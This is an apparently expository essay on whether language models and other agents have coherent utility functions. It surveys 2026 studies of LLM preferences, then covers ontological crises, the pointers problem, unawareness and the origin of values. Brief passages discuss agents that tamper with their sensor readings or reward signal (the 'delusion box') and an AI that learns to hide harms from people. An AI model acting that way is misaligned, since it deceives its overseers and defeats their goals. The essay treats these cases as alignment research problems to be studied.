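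Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one on each occasion, so its combined answers can be circular, like the votes of the three company directors. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one, but this doesn't always mean the model has several sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American city has more people, even though that question has a correct answer. In such cases, the rankings are more likely to be different ways of guessing.

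### Do models obey the axioms?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often.

The researchers then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. With reasoning switched on, it chose gambles almost exactly by their average payout. For example, it would give up a sure $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $100, because the gamble pays $10 on average. Pascal and Fermat valued gambles the same way. A model can learn this calculation from textbooks, so its choices may reflect knowledge of the standard method rather than a desire for money.

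Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. After a prompt that described mild fear, the model never gambled. The axioms don't require a fixed utility function, so we could say that the prompt replaced one with another. But emotional prompts also made the model obey the axioms slightly less often. Even without such prompts, it strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown one. If it has this preference whichever colour wins, it makes the same choices as Ellsberg's participants and violates Savage's axioms.

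### Does forced choice create the preferences?

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treated growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, though they noted that decisive answers might still be arbitrary.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models chose one of these two neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent completeness of models' preferences therefore seems to come from forcing them to choose.

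When models could give neutral answers about the values but still had to choose in concrete dilemmas, the preferences they did state agreed better with their choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

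Other results suggest caution in treating a model's definite answers as evidence of its preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A high score shows that the model follows the format, but a model that chose arbitrarily could also get a perfect score. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on selection problems that had no solution, with "none of the above" as a possible answer. The models chose it only 3 to 61 per cent of the time. The problems concerned preferences that the researchers supplied, not the models' own, but the results show that a model may give a definite answer when it has no good basis for one.

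A defender can reply that experiments on people often force a choice too, and that forcing an answer doesn't make thousands of answers fit one ranking. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the choices are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the ranking is complete. A model could produce an orderly ranking by applying a simple rule, such as choosing the description that sounds more pleasant, to pairs it would otherwise leave unranked.

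A model may answer "Depends" without treating the options as incomparable, just as someone choosing between truthfulness and privacy may reasonably want to know the details first. Researchers could distinguish indifference from incomparability by using Ajayi and colleagues' ladders to apply Thornley's small-improvement test. If a model answers "Equal Preference" for a medicine and a kayak, and still does so when the medicine is slightly better, it is treating the two as incomparable.

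### Do the preferences guide action?

People show that they want something partly by working for it. The LessWrong forum post *do llms have desires* points out that a model has no opportunity to do this when it chooses between two descriptions.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models' preferences act as incentives. The researchers first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about saving the lives of different groups. These utilities predicted choices between held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models compared the entries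 without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often judges chose the first, leaving out ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
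| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, which doesn't by itself show that the models aren't maximisers. If effort has no downside, a maximiser should do its best for any outcome that is better than losing, so it would work equally hard for its first choice and its tenth. But encouragement improved the models' work even though a children's hospital stood to benefit in both versions of the prompt, so the models hadn't been doing their best for a good cause without it.

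The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would pay. That can't be the whole explanation, because they did worse work when the outcome was harmful. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this result may reflect a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than a general concern for consequences.

A better defence is that the researchers fitted the wrong utility function. An assistant's strongest preference may be to do what the user asks, and its ranking of nationalities may matter little by comparison. Encouragement would then work because it tells the model what the user wants. This is plausible, but it needs its own test. We would have to measure how the model trades instructions off against each other, then predict what it does when they conflict.

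Models' preferences do predict some of their behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied five leading models without telling them to act on their preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Giving advice and naming a painting are close to stating a preference, which may explain why preferences predicted them better than task performance.

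Wang and colleagues made the choice more consequential by having models start work on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetising words, than for creative tasks of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything, which was usually contemplative. These are stable tendencies that developers probably didn't intend. But choosing a task takes only one line of text, so these results don't show whether a model would give anything up or make a plan to get the task it prefers.

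### Separating beliefs from preferences

Most of these experiments measure only a model's preferences, but its choices also depend on its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties on outcomes that best explained the decisions.

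Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. A maximiser should diagnose the disease if its probability is above 50 per cent, rule it out below 12.5 per cent and defer in between. Rules like this with the best-fitting costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while rules using the costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24 to 60 per cent. Even the higher figures call for caution, because some models almost always deferred in some settings, and always deferring is consistent with a utility function that makes deferring free.

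The researchers then added a probability to the prompt. A more accurate probability may change a maximiser's decisions, but it should not change its utilities. Instead, the models' choices implied different utilities, as if deferring had become less desirable. This happened even when the added number was the model's own earlier estimate. With a probability in the prompt, the models were much more consistent, and their decisions matched the newly fitted utilities at least 85 per cent of the time. So the models can apply a utility-based rule to a given probability, but which rule they apply depends on whether the prompt includes a probability.

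A utility function can still usefully summarise behaviour under one kind of prompt. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. Costs refitted to the new decisions accounted well for how much the instruction had helped, with a correlation of 0.91.

Some models are used to estimate what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the prices are $220 and $360, the second flight should become equally attractive once it is $40 cheaper. When asked directly about that price change, the models often gave a conflicting answer,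 and no single utility function fitted all of any one model's estimates. This matters for shopping assistants, but it isn't evidence about the models' own preferences, because someone with perfectly consistent tastes could still make inconsistent guesses about another person's.

### Are mistakes in long tasks systematic?

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make similar mistakes each time it repeats a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how models fail. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into bias (the error in the average result) and variance (the scatter around that average).

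Suppose two delivery robots are meant to stop at a door. One always stops three metres to the left. The other stops three metres to the left half the time and three metres to the right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9 square metres, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. We could predict the first robot's behaviour well by assuming it is aiming for the wrong spot.

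Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same task, longer ones were also more scattered, though about equally successful, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions but tended to make more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

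A model can become more reliable even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, variance's share of the error rises from 40 to 67 per cent. The method also measures distance from the correct answer rather than consistency of purpose, and a chess player who always tries to win may still lose in a different way each time.

The tasks also had clear and correct objectives. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers trained a model on a badly specified objective, bias would come to dominate its errors as the model improved. So their results are good evidence that these models often failed erratically on long tasks, but weaker evidence that more advanced systems won't consistently pursue a wrong goal. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces the scatter, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo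 its actions and try again.

### What a stronger test would measure

A stronger test is to fit a utility function in one setting and use it to predict actions in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with economic games. It fitted preferences to models' answers to separate questions, then used them to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game. The predictions differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves. Poor planning can't explain that gap, because there was nothing left to plan for in the last round.

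The next step would be to test the model on a longer task that involves risk. Suppose a model's choices between pairs give three outcomes the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0, like the courier's. The researchers could then give the model a project with a safe plan that leads to the middle outcome and a risky plan that leads to either the best or the worst. The model should switch to the risky plan when it thinks the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The researchers would ask for its estimate in a separate conversation, then change the evidence about the risk and nothing else in the prompt. If the switching point moved away from 60 per cent, the original utilities would be a poor guide to the model's plans.

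Researchers could also block the model's usual route to its preferred outcome and see whether it finds another, as some tests of goal-directedness do. They should compare the utility model's predictions with those of simpler rules, such as following the most recent instruction or copying the usual response to similar requests. Giving people the same tasks would also help, because we don't know how well a person's answers about parrots and kayaks would predict their work on a grant application.

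## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

A utility function that fits an agent's choices in one setting can fail in another because the agent's world model has changed, and the agent can score only what that model contains. Suppose a designer tells a machine to maximise diamonds. Its first world model lists objects by kind, such as diamonds, glass beads and lumps of coal, and its utility function counts the entries labelled "diamond". The machine then learns chemistry and replaces the list with a model of atoms, their positions and their bonds. Nothing in the new model is labelled "diamond", so the old function has nothing to count. If the program returns 0 in such cases, every action has the same expected utility.

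*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model describes. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designer wants diamonds, not readings, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the readings than to get diamonds.

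### Carrying utilities from the old model to the new

De Blanc's alternative is a translation, φ, which takes each state of the new model and gives a probability to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. To choose φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes the two models agree as closely as possible:

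1. Translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same in the other direction, starting from an old state.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
4. Add up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and search for the translations with the smallest total.

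The names of the states don't affect this, so it doesn't matter whether the word "diamond" also appears in the new model.

A simplified version that compares only sensor readings shows how the method would treat our machine. Suppose the old model contains two kinds of clear stone, diamond (utility 1) and glass (utility 0). Diamond passes the machine's hardness test 95 per cent of the time and glass passes 5 per cent. The new model has three substances. One is silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as moissanite, and it passes 86 per cent of the time.

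| Substance in the new model | Chance of passing | Old description that predicts the same | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon lattice | 95% | Certainly diamond | 1 |
| Silicon carbide | 86% | 90% diamond, 10% glass | 0.9 |
| Silica glass | 5% | Certainly glass | 0 |

The middle row follows from (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.86. If the machine can make either 100 diamonds or 120 moissanites, it will make the moissanites, for a utility of 108. The translation is accurate about the test, but the designer would probably not be pleased. A machine with more tests could tell the two stones apart better.

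De Blanc tried the full method on a different problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started with random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would have been about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

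This is the intuitive answer, though de Blanc mentions that someone might instead tell the agent to stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, it is too slow for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The method also treats all mismatches alike, even though a designer who wants diamonds would care much more about errors involving diamonds than about errors involving glass.

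### Writing a goal for a model that doesn't exist yet

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asked how to write the utility function in the first place. He was responding to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that maximises a reward reading chooses the box because the box can give it the highest possible reading at every step, and it expects less without it.

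Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who can't see or hear the dogs but concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, and is therefore content. If our machine's model gives an 80 per cent chance that a locked drawer contains ten diamonds and a 20 per cent chance that it is empty, the drawer adds 8 to the machine's expected utility. Taping a photograph of diamonds over the camera adds nothing, because the model includes the machine's own actions, so the machine attributes the image to the photograph.

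The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. To get around this, Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or tables of numbers, to match to structures in whatever model it learns. For example, a specification that included diamond's density, about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, would pick out the carbon lattice and exclude silicon carbide, whose density is about 3.2. A set of photographs might match both materials.

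This works only if the designer knows something about the environment. In chess, the designer knows everything and can write the goal directly. In a completely unknown environment, the designer has nothing to specify. Hibbard thinks that the physical world lies in between and that the approach should work there, but he gives only two simple examples and no general proof. If nothing in the agent's model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps searching. An agent that continues to learn must also repeat the matching whenever its model changes, and a specification that suited the old model may pick out different things in the new one.

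### The pointers problem

The goal may also belong to a person, and the better world model to a machine that is trying to help. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things a person infers using their world model rather than observes directly, as when we see a sparkle and infer a diamond.

Someone who bought a diamond ring in 1700 wanted a real diamond, not just the belief that they had one. But they had never heard of carbon atoms, so they didn't think of what they valued as an arrangement of atoms. Wentworth's problem is to say what "diamond" in the buyer's model corresponds to in the world, or in somebody else's model of it, and what "corresponds" means.

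A buyer who can't tell moissanite from diamond will pay the same for both, although they want only one of them, so their purchases don't show which. Asking people to rank pictures has a similar flaw. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and the person gives low rankings to those with mass graves in the news. The AI may learn only that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but then they would have to predict the results themselves, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's.

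The machine may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but its own model may not define the things the person values. Some of those things may not exist in any model that predicts well. Wentworth gives the example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

Wentworth doesn't offer a solution but thinks many concepts correspond to something in the world. Trees share a pattern, so we can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. Diamonds are a good case for the same reason, since a single arrangement of carbon atoms makes them hard, clear and good at conducting heat. Jade is a more difficult case because the name covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as the chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863. A machine that had been maximising jade would have to decide, once it learned this,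 whether to collect both.

### Giving values to events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that part of the trouble comes from an assumption that expected utility theory doesn't need. Under this assumption, which Demski calls "reductive utility", a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, a utility function gives each world a number, and a computer could calculate that number. For our machine, the function would have to contain a diamond detector that worked on atoms, or on whatever physics turned out to describe. An agent that hasn't learned physics can't have such a function.

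Demski prefers a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It gives probabilities and values directly to events, which can be anything the agent is able to think about, including "I find a diamond". If A and B are events that can't both happen, the values must satisfy an averaging formula:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

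where P is the probability of an event and V is its value. Suppose the machine gives "I find a large diamond" a probability of 0.1 and a value of 10, and "I find a small diamond" a probability of 0.3 and a value of 2. The value of "I find a diamond" is then (1 + 0.6) / 0.4 = 4. The machine can use that number without describing the rest of the universe.

In the usual theory, the agent first values complete worlds and then averages those values to value events. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the values of events come first and need only be consistent with one another. Bolker's proof assumes that every event can be split further, for instance by whether some coin lands heads, so the agent never reaches a complete world. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an agent's preferences no longer determine its beliefs. Two probability functions can fit the same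 preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely.

The framework helps in an ontological crisis because the machine can keep "diamond" in its model and add atoms alongside it. Suppose the machine assigns a value of 10 to a stone that passes the hardness test, then learns that 90 per cent of such stones are carbon and 10 per cent are silicon carbide. If the old value is still right, the two new values must average to 10, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. Values of 11 for carbon and 1 for silicon carbide meet this condition, but so do values of 10 for both. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether silicon carbide counts as diamond, and it doesn't require the machine to keep the old value of 10 after learning chemistry.

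*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) makes a newer case for the framework, based on the idea that an agent is part of the world it models. The agent can assign probabilities to its own actions, because "I will dig here" is an event like any other. Unlike an agent in Savage's theory, it needn't rank options it considers impossible. The essay doesn't claim that the framework solves every problem for such agents.

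Demski also thinks the framework can handle some goals that no computer could score. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program that scored complete histories would have to search each one for a press, and would never finish if there wasn't one. But the agent only needs a probability that it will press. If it starts with a 50 per cent chance of never pressing, a 25 per cent chance of pressing on the first day, 12.5 per cent on the second and so on, its expected utility is 0. This falls to −3.3 after one day without a press, −6 after two and −7.8 after three, so the agent can see that its prospects are getting worse as it waits.

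Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, reviewed the essay and wasn't persuaded. If a randomly chosen computer program decides when the button gets pressed, the chance of a press on any particular day is computable, but the chance of a press ever happening isn't. Kosoy also doubts that anybody needs goals of this kind, and argues that the framework only hints at a solution to the crisis until someone explains what language the events are in and how the events' values change as the agent learns. This seems right, and the two possible sets of values for moissanite are an example of what is missing. Demski's narrower claim still holds, though, because an agent can have coherent preferences without a function over complete worlds.

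### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Besides redescribing familiar stones, the machine that learns chemistry may discover that it can make diamonds by squeezing graphite, an option it had never considered. Economists and philosophers call its earlier condition unawareness. Unawareness differs from giving something a low probability, because an agent can't include a possibility in its calculations if it has never thought of it. Savage's small worlds exclude unawareness by assumption.

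*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models what happens when an agent becomes aware of new acts or consequences. Each possible state specifies what every act would lead to. Suppose the machine can dig on a hill or by a river, and each dig yields either a diamond or nothing. There are then four states. If the machine learns that a dig can also yield moissanite, there are nine. If it instead learns of a third act, squeezing graphite, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to whether squeezing yields a diamond.

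People can also discover a new link between known acts and known consequences. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors didn't realise that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever.

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old states keep their relative probabilities when new states are added. Suppose the four original states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the machine now gives the five new states a total of 0.2. The probabilities of the old states each fall by a fifth, to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an agent rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor.

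In Karni and Vierø's theorem, the new utility function also agrees with the old one about every old consequence, because one of the axioms is that discoveries don't change how the agent ranks lotteries over those consequences. The theorem doesn't determine how probable the new states are. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either.

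The axiom about lotteries assumes away the hardest part of the diamond machine's problem, because it requires "I get a diamond" to be the same consequence before and after the discovery. If the machine used to call moissanite "diamond", it must decide which of the two stones its old utility applied to before it can keep that utility.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to the rule that becoming aware of new possibilities shouldn't change the ratio between the probabilities of old ones. In one example, you don't know whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the film's language could be simple or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language, which you associate with thrillers. To add some numbers of our own, suppose you first thought the two genres equally likely. You now give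 simple language an 80 per cent chance, and think that 70 per cent of simple films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers. The chance of a thriller becomes (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3), or 62 per cent. The ratio between the probabilities of the two genres has changed without your being irrational.

A defender can divide this into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of the language level without changing any ratios and then learns something about it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to cause the second step. They also reject a weaker rule, which requires only that probabilities conditional on the old possibilities stay fixed. In the cinema example, the old possibilities still cover every case, so this rule would also keep the chance of a thriller at 50 per cent. They conclude that Karni and Vierø's rule holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the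 comparison between the old ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction can save the general version of the rule.

An agent might prepare for surprises by adding a possibility called "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense when the agent can't say what the "something else" includes. Putting a value on it looks even harder, although Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to give a utility to consequences the agent can't yet imagine. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still expect their awareness to grow without knowing what they will become aware of. For example, someone planning to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus could expect unpleasant surprises from the moth. But the book takes the planner's basic ends as given and leaves their analysis to others.

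Growing awareness also complicates the arguments about exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that try to follow the policy that was best from their earlier point of view. It shows that when awareness can grow, no such agent can always both meet a particular standard of optimality in advance and avoid exploitation. It recommends keeping that standard and accepting some exploitation.

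An agent may also never discover that its model is wrong. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents that choose actions using a model of what causes what, and revise the model when they see something it can't explain. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays for dead cobras, and people start to breed them for the money. The governor hadn't thought of this, but learns that the model was wrong when the number of snakes grows. In another, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun wouldn't otherwise rise. The sun rises each day, so they never have a reason to stop. Likewise, a machine that tested its stones only against glass might collect moissanite for ever without discovering that it isn't diamond.

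Halpern and colleagues treat utility as one of the variables in the model, so their agent can be wrong about what produces utility and can learn from experience. If the agent can observe its utility after each action, its goal stays defined when its model changes. But an observed utility works like a reward signal, so it raises de Blanc's original worry about agents that tamper with the signal.

### Can the goal stay fixed while beliefs change?

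The standard model keeps probabilities and utilities separate, so learning changes only the probabilities. Richard Ngo, who proposed modelling agents as coalitions, argues that this separation is too neat because beliefs and goals share concepts and so change together. For example, a machine might use the concept "diamond" both to predict which stones will scratch glass and to decide which stones to collect. If it learns chemistry and refines the concept to make better predictions, it also changes which stones it tries to collect.

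The change can be large even if everyone agrees that a diamond is a carbon lattice. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If the machine's goal is to have as many diamonds as possible, and a lattice of a hundred atoms counts as one, it can get about 5 × 10²⁰ diamonds from that gram, so it should grind up every large stone it owns. If it measures diamond by weight, grinding achieves nothing. When all its stones were about the same size, maximising the number of diamonds and maximising their total weight led to the same actions, so nobody had to choose between them.

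A defender of fixed goals can reply that the machine should keep its original concept and treat chemistry as a theory about how diamonds behave. Kosoy defends a view like this, in which the utility function comes with its own model of the things it values. Those things can have fuzzy boundaries, and microscopic physics only adds detail about how they change. This would work well for ordinary diamonds but seems less helpful for dust and moissanite, because the machine never had to classify them using the original concept.

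Demski replied that people don't keep to one set of concepts. Someone may think about a party in terms of both costs and benefits and good and bad energy, and combining the two can take philosophical work. Demski sees no reason to assume that such work ever ends in a fixed list of things to value. Kosoy answered that people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that we shouldn't expect a mathematical principle of rationality to determine how they change. To help someone, an AI would have to learn from evidence how that person's preferences change.

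## Where do an agent's values come from?

Expected utility theory explains how an agent should choose once it has a utility function, but such choices can't fully explain where the function came from. Suppose an engineer lets the courier robot pick its own utility for late delivery, which is currently 0.6. The robot needs a standard for comparing the possible numbers. If it uses its present function, no number is better than 0.6, because a robot with a different number would sometimes take a route that the present function scores lower. An older function might have ranked another number higher, but then we have to explain the older function. If we keep going back, we either never stop or reach a function that no agent chose by maximising utility.

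The economist Milton Friedman left it to psychologists to explain people's wants and to economists to work out the consequences. That works well while the wants stay the same. But *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes a man called Sylvester, who has to rank being a dentist, being a poet and making a lot of money. He decides that he would be happiest as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, and he regrets the money he won't earn. His behaviour could be explained by a change in his ranking that put poetry first, but such a change, like a momentary shift in utility, could explain away any odd choice. We need a separate account of how values form and change to know when this explanation is justified.

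### Fixed tastes and changing skills

One response is to deny that values change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, so economists should look to prices and incomes to explain why behaviour changes or differs between people.

This seems to conflict with the fact that people who hear more good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker answer that people want what they call music appreciation, which they produce using their time and skill, rather than hours of music as such. As listeners gain experience, they need less time to produce the same amount of appreciation, so they choose to produce more of it.

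Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will produce. We can add some numbers to compare the two:

| | Music | Heroin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment per hour or dose at first | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoyment per hour or dose after long exposure | 4 | 0.25 |
| Cost of a unit of enjoyment | Falls to a quarter | Rises fourfold |
| Enjoyment the person then chooses | 8 | 0.5 |
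| Hours or doses needed for it | 2 | 2 |

The listener and the heroin user both double their use, although neither one's tastes have changed. The listener's use rises because demand for appreciation responds strongly to its cost, and the heroin user's rises because demand for euphoria responds weakly. Stigler and Becker conclude that this weak response causes heroin addiction, whereas most people assume that the addiction causes the weak response. They also predict that a tax on a harmful drug will mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much.

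The approach gives economists a reason to keep looking for explanations. For example, old people may adapt less than young people when a country changes quickly because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills, so economists don't have to assume that old people are more stubborn.

But nobody can observe units of appreciation or euphoria, so a critic can say that Stigler and Becker have only moved the change from tastes to skills. They accept that their hypothesis is "trivial" in one sense, since it is just an instruction to economists to apply their usual methods as widely as possible, and they defend it by its results. It also implies that a heroin user who correctly foresaw all the effects is better off, by their one unchanging utility function, than if someone had prevented the first dose. The hypothesis therefore cannot describe a person who would now be horrified by what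 they will later want.

Even if tastes are fixed, we still need to know where they came from. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### Preferences that stand in for fitness

Natural selection can end the regress because it doesn't need a utility function of its own. Animals whose preferences led them to leave more descendants passed those preferences on. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have studied why this process didn't just produce a desire for descendants. Part of the answer is that an animal can't learn in one lifetime which actions lead to more descendants, since it has few offspring and the results come late. It can learn quickly which actions lead to food, so a preference for food is more useful. Such a preference stands in for fitness only in conditions like those in which it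 evolved. A taste for sugar, which helps when the only sweet thing nearby is ripe fruit, does harm when soft drinks are cheap.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated agents that learn to increase a reward. They judged how well each agent did by a separate measure, its fitness, and searched for the reward function that gave agents the highest average fitness across many environments.

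The agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary between lifetimes. Eating adds one unit of fitness and satisfies the agent's hunger for a single step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after each drink thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The agent starts out knowing none of this and learns by trial and error.

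Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

(The agent is rarely fed, so the odd order of the last two numbers probably matters little.)

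Many rewards produced fitter agents than any reward that depended only on eating. All of these fitter rewards penalised being thirsty while hungry, and the ideal penalty was small (0.04). With some other rewards, agents valued relief from thirst so much that they stayed near the water and ate too little.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was now inside two boxes, and the agent could eat it only in the single step after opening a closed box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open, instead of the usual −0.05. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

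These results depend on the agent being a limited learner. A perfect planner that already knew the rules would need no penalty for thirst, since it would drink whenever drinking led to more meals. The learner plans too poorly to discover quickly that water is a means to food, so water has final value for it, meaning that water counts for its own sake. Some human final values may have a similar origin.

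The experiment shows that selection *can* produce such values, but it doesn't show how evolution produced ours, because Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a short list and chose the measure of fitness themselves. An evolutionary explanation of a value also gives people no reason to keep it. For example, someone who learns why they crave sugar can still decide to eat less of it.

### Goals as predictions

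Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes a goal as a prediction that the agent acts to make true. In Levine's version, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a probability to each observation it might make. The observations it "expects" under g are the ones it wants. An agent's utility over time is then

u = log g(x₁) + log g(x₂) + … + log g(x_N)

where x₁ to x_N are its observations.

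Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm, 0.09 to feeling chilly and 0.01 to feeling freezing. The utility of each feeling is the natural logarithm of its probability, so the utilities are −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. If the creature puts on a coat, it will be warm with probability 0.95 and chilly otherwise, for an expected utility of −0.22. Without the coat, its chances of being warm, chilly and freezing are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an expected utility of −1.70, so it puts on the coat.

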